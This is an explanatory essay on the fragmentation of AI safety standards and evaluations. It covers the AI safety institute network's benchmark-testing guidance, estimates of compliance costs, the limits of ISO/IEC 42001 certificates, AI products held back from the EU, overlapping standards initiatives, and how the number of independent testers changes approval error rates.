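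This advice applies to automated tests that use existing benchmarks. The network left out tests of agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Members have agreed first on the easier part, although frontier developers' safety frameworks depend heavily on the tests left out. UK AISI writes that members will pay particular attention to agents next.

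Even if everyone agrees on a test method, outsiders may have to trust the tester on some of the most important results because they cannot check them. Canada's institute argued in a companion article for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and details of how to get past safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers. It could also spoil the tests, because developers might train later models on the questions.

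The guidance builds on a NIST draft about benchmark testing. In February, NIST (2026) said that the network's emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests. American cooperation on measurement therefore continued even though the government had turned away from "safety", perhaps partly because the common text resembled what American officials had already written.

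### What companies say it costs them

Many complain about the financial cost of fragmentation, but few have measured it. In its 2025 policy paper, the ICC argues that duplicate and conflicting standards make it more expensive to do business across borders, but it supports this with argument rather than cost figures. It also mentions obstacles to adoption that a single standard would not remove: many organisations do not know about AI standards or lack the technical expertise to adopt them.

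For a 2025 study, Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel interviewed European AI providers about the AI Act's standards. The providers worried that the standards would come too late to implement properly and that small companies had little influence over the drafting. Companies that want more time have an interest in giving such answers, but later delays confirmed their concern about timing. Lateness is also a different problem from fragmentation, because a single world standard could be just as late.

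The best-known estimate comes from finance. In 2018 the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, which represents business groups, surveyed more than 250 regulatory and compliance leaders at financial institutions. Respondents typically put the cost of differences between countries' financial regulations at 5% to 10% of their institution's annual turnover. The sponsors estimated the total at $780 billion a year.

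The figure warrants caution because both sponsors wanted governments to align their rules, and respondents estimated their own costs without an audit. It is also hard to tell how much of a bank's compliance spending is due to differences between rules. The survey covered financial regulation in general, so its percentages do not apply to AI.

About half the survey's respondents said that dealing with different rules had taken resources away from managing risk. If the same happened at an AI company, engineers might spend a month rewriting one test report in three formats instead of looking for new dangers. A survey of AI developers would provide better evidence if it asked for staff hours and the number of safety tests before and after a new rule took effect, rather than asking a general question about burden.

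Companies can also reduce the duplication by using the same documents for ISO, NIST and the EU where the requirements overlap. The savings matter most to small firms, because preparing a technical file costs about the same for a product with 100 customers as for one with a million.

### Certificates that prove less than buyers think

Consultants and software vendors commonly advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification as preparation for the AI Act. This is partly fair, but a buyer may wrongly assume that the certificate shows compliance with the Act.

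A certificate can also cover less of a company than the certification logo on its website suggests. Suppose a software company has its customer-service chatbot team certified, but a separate team makes its job-screening tool. No auditor has examined how that team builds the tool, let alone tested whether it treats applicants fairly. The certificate states which activities it covers, but an employer who sees only the logo may assume that an auditor has examined how the screening tool was built.

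It is too early to say how much harm such misunderstandings do. The Act's duties for hiring tools do not begin until December 2027, so no provider can yet have used an ISO certificate to hide a breach of them. The risk will grow after that date if employers accept the certificate in place of the provider's declaration that the tool meets the Act. A seller could bring this about without lying, by choosing the cheaper document and not correcting the buyer's mistake.

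### Products held back from Europe

Developers can also respond to different rules by keeping a product out of the stricter market. In June 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing European competition law, and brought them to European iPhones the following April. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

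Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 under a licence that gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to its image-reading models. They could still use products that others had built with those models. A customer in Madrid could use an American app built with one, but a safety researcher in the same city had no licence to download and test the model itself. The licence reduced the number of European experts who could look for the models' faults, even though Europeans could still be exposed to them.

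A delay can also produce evidence. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of Bard, its chatbot at the time, after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. Google launched Bard there in July with more explanations and controls for users. The regulator could ask for these because Google wanted to enter the market, much as the SEC could demand extra figures from Daimler-Benz.

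These disputes concerned privacy and competition law and took place before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. They are good evidence that companies treat markets differently when the rules differ, but weak evidence that differences between safety standards cause delays. The evidence also rests largely on the companies' own explanations, and a company that wants the rules relaxed has a reason to blame regulation for a delay that also suits its engineers.

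### Eighteen initiatives and the subjects they neglect

A count of 18 uncoordinated AI standards initiatives in 2026 comes from Zenity (2026), a company that sells security products for AI agents. Its list covers many kinds of AI security efforts, including information-sharing groups, open-source tools and a project that uses AI to find software flaws. Zenity places only six of the 18 in its category for shared standards and best practices. Some of the 18 had existed for years, though at least six started between April and August 2026.

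Zenity found that seven initiatives were working on the security of AI agents, with no visible coordination between most of them. If two of these initiatives wrote different rules for how an agent proves which company it acts for, a bank's agent might follow one rule and a shop's payment system the other. Engineers would then have to build a connection between the two systems and check it for new weaknesses. In this case, fragmentation could create a security risk as well as extra expense.

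Other subjects received much less attention. Only two or three initiatives dealt with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or other catastrophic risks, two or three with certification and compliance, and one with content moderation. Zenity concludes that most AI safety governance remains voluntary and self-reported.

The number of initiatives is only a rough measure of effort, because one well-funded laboratory may do more than seven committees. Zenity also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to agent security. Even so, the uneven spread suggests a problem that company surveys would miss. If seven groups each assigned ten experts to agents and two groups each assigned ten to catastrophic risks, 70 people would work on agents and 20 on catastrophic risks. Merging some of the agent projects could free people for neglected subjects, provided they had the right skills and someone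 would pay them to move.

Some of the groups have started to coordinate. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes an arrangement called MOSAIC in which AI security groups plan to share information about their scope, schedules and publications. They also intend to agree on common definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk". MOSAIC adds no new committee and leaves each group in charge of its own work. Zenity recommends a similar approach, in which the initiatives would exchange information before their standards become hard to change, without merging into one body.

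The largest companies could also carry information between the groups. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives, and Anthropic takes part in eight. But if the same few companies supply much of the expertise, they may also bring the same assumptions to each group, and the 18 initiatives would then be less varied than they appear.

### When different methods are safer

Variety between testers can expose mistakes. Singapore's first GSM8K score looked plausible, and the institutes discovered it was wrong only because two other teams had different numbers. If all three had used Singapore's software, they would probably have agreed on a score about six points too low and had no reason to look further. Similarly, every laboratory that uses the hacking puzzle with the wrong file name will underestimate its models until someone corrects the name.

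Having several methods also lets people find out which works best. If one country requires ten attempts per test and another requires one, researchers can later check which results better predicted what attackers managed to do. A world standard adopted too early would prevent that comparison. It could also be slow to correct, since dozens of national bodies might have to agree on each change.

The protection that variety gives depends on who decides what happens when testers disagree. Suppose a tester has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of failing a safe one. The table compares one such tester with three, assuming that independent testers make unrelated mistakes.

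| Arrangement | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model is stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| One tester | 20% | 10% |
| Three testers with the same test and the same errors | 20% | 10% |
| Three independent testers, and one pass is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Three independent testers, and all must pass the model | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Three identical tests cost three times as much as one and add no information. Three independent tests can make approval much safer or much more dangerous than a single test, depending on how many a developer must pass. Requiring only one pass is more dangerous and resembles mutual recognition, in which a developer that fails in one country can try the next and then sell everywhere. Requiring all three passes blocks nearly every dangerous model but also stops more than a quarter of the safe ones, so it makes sense mainly where approving a dangerous model could be catastrophic.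 In practice, testers who read the same research and use the same benchmarks will share some errors, so adding testers helps less than in the table.

Independent testers have asked for this kind of variety. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all frontier AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Under the proposal, each company would bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and would allow and encourage them to disclose disagreements with each other or with its staff. The evaluators would keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Some signatories could gain work from the proposal, but these conditions would make it harder for a developer to hire several testers and publish only the most flattering result.

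Publishing disagreements helps only if readers can tell what caused them. In the SQuAD2.0 test, the three institutes reported all their scores with the prompts they used, so readers could see that the highest score came from the team that had worked hardest to get better answers from the model. Someone worried about misuse would pay most attention to that score, because a determined attacker would make the same effort.
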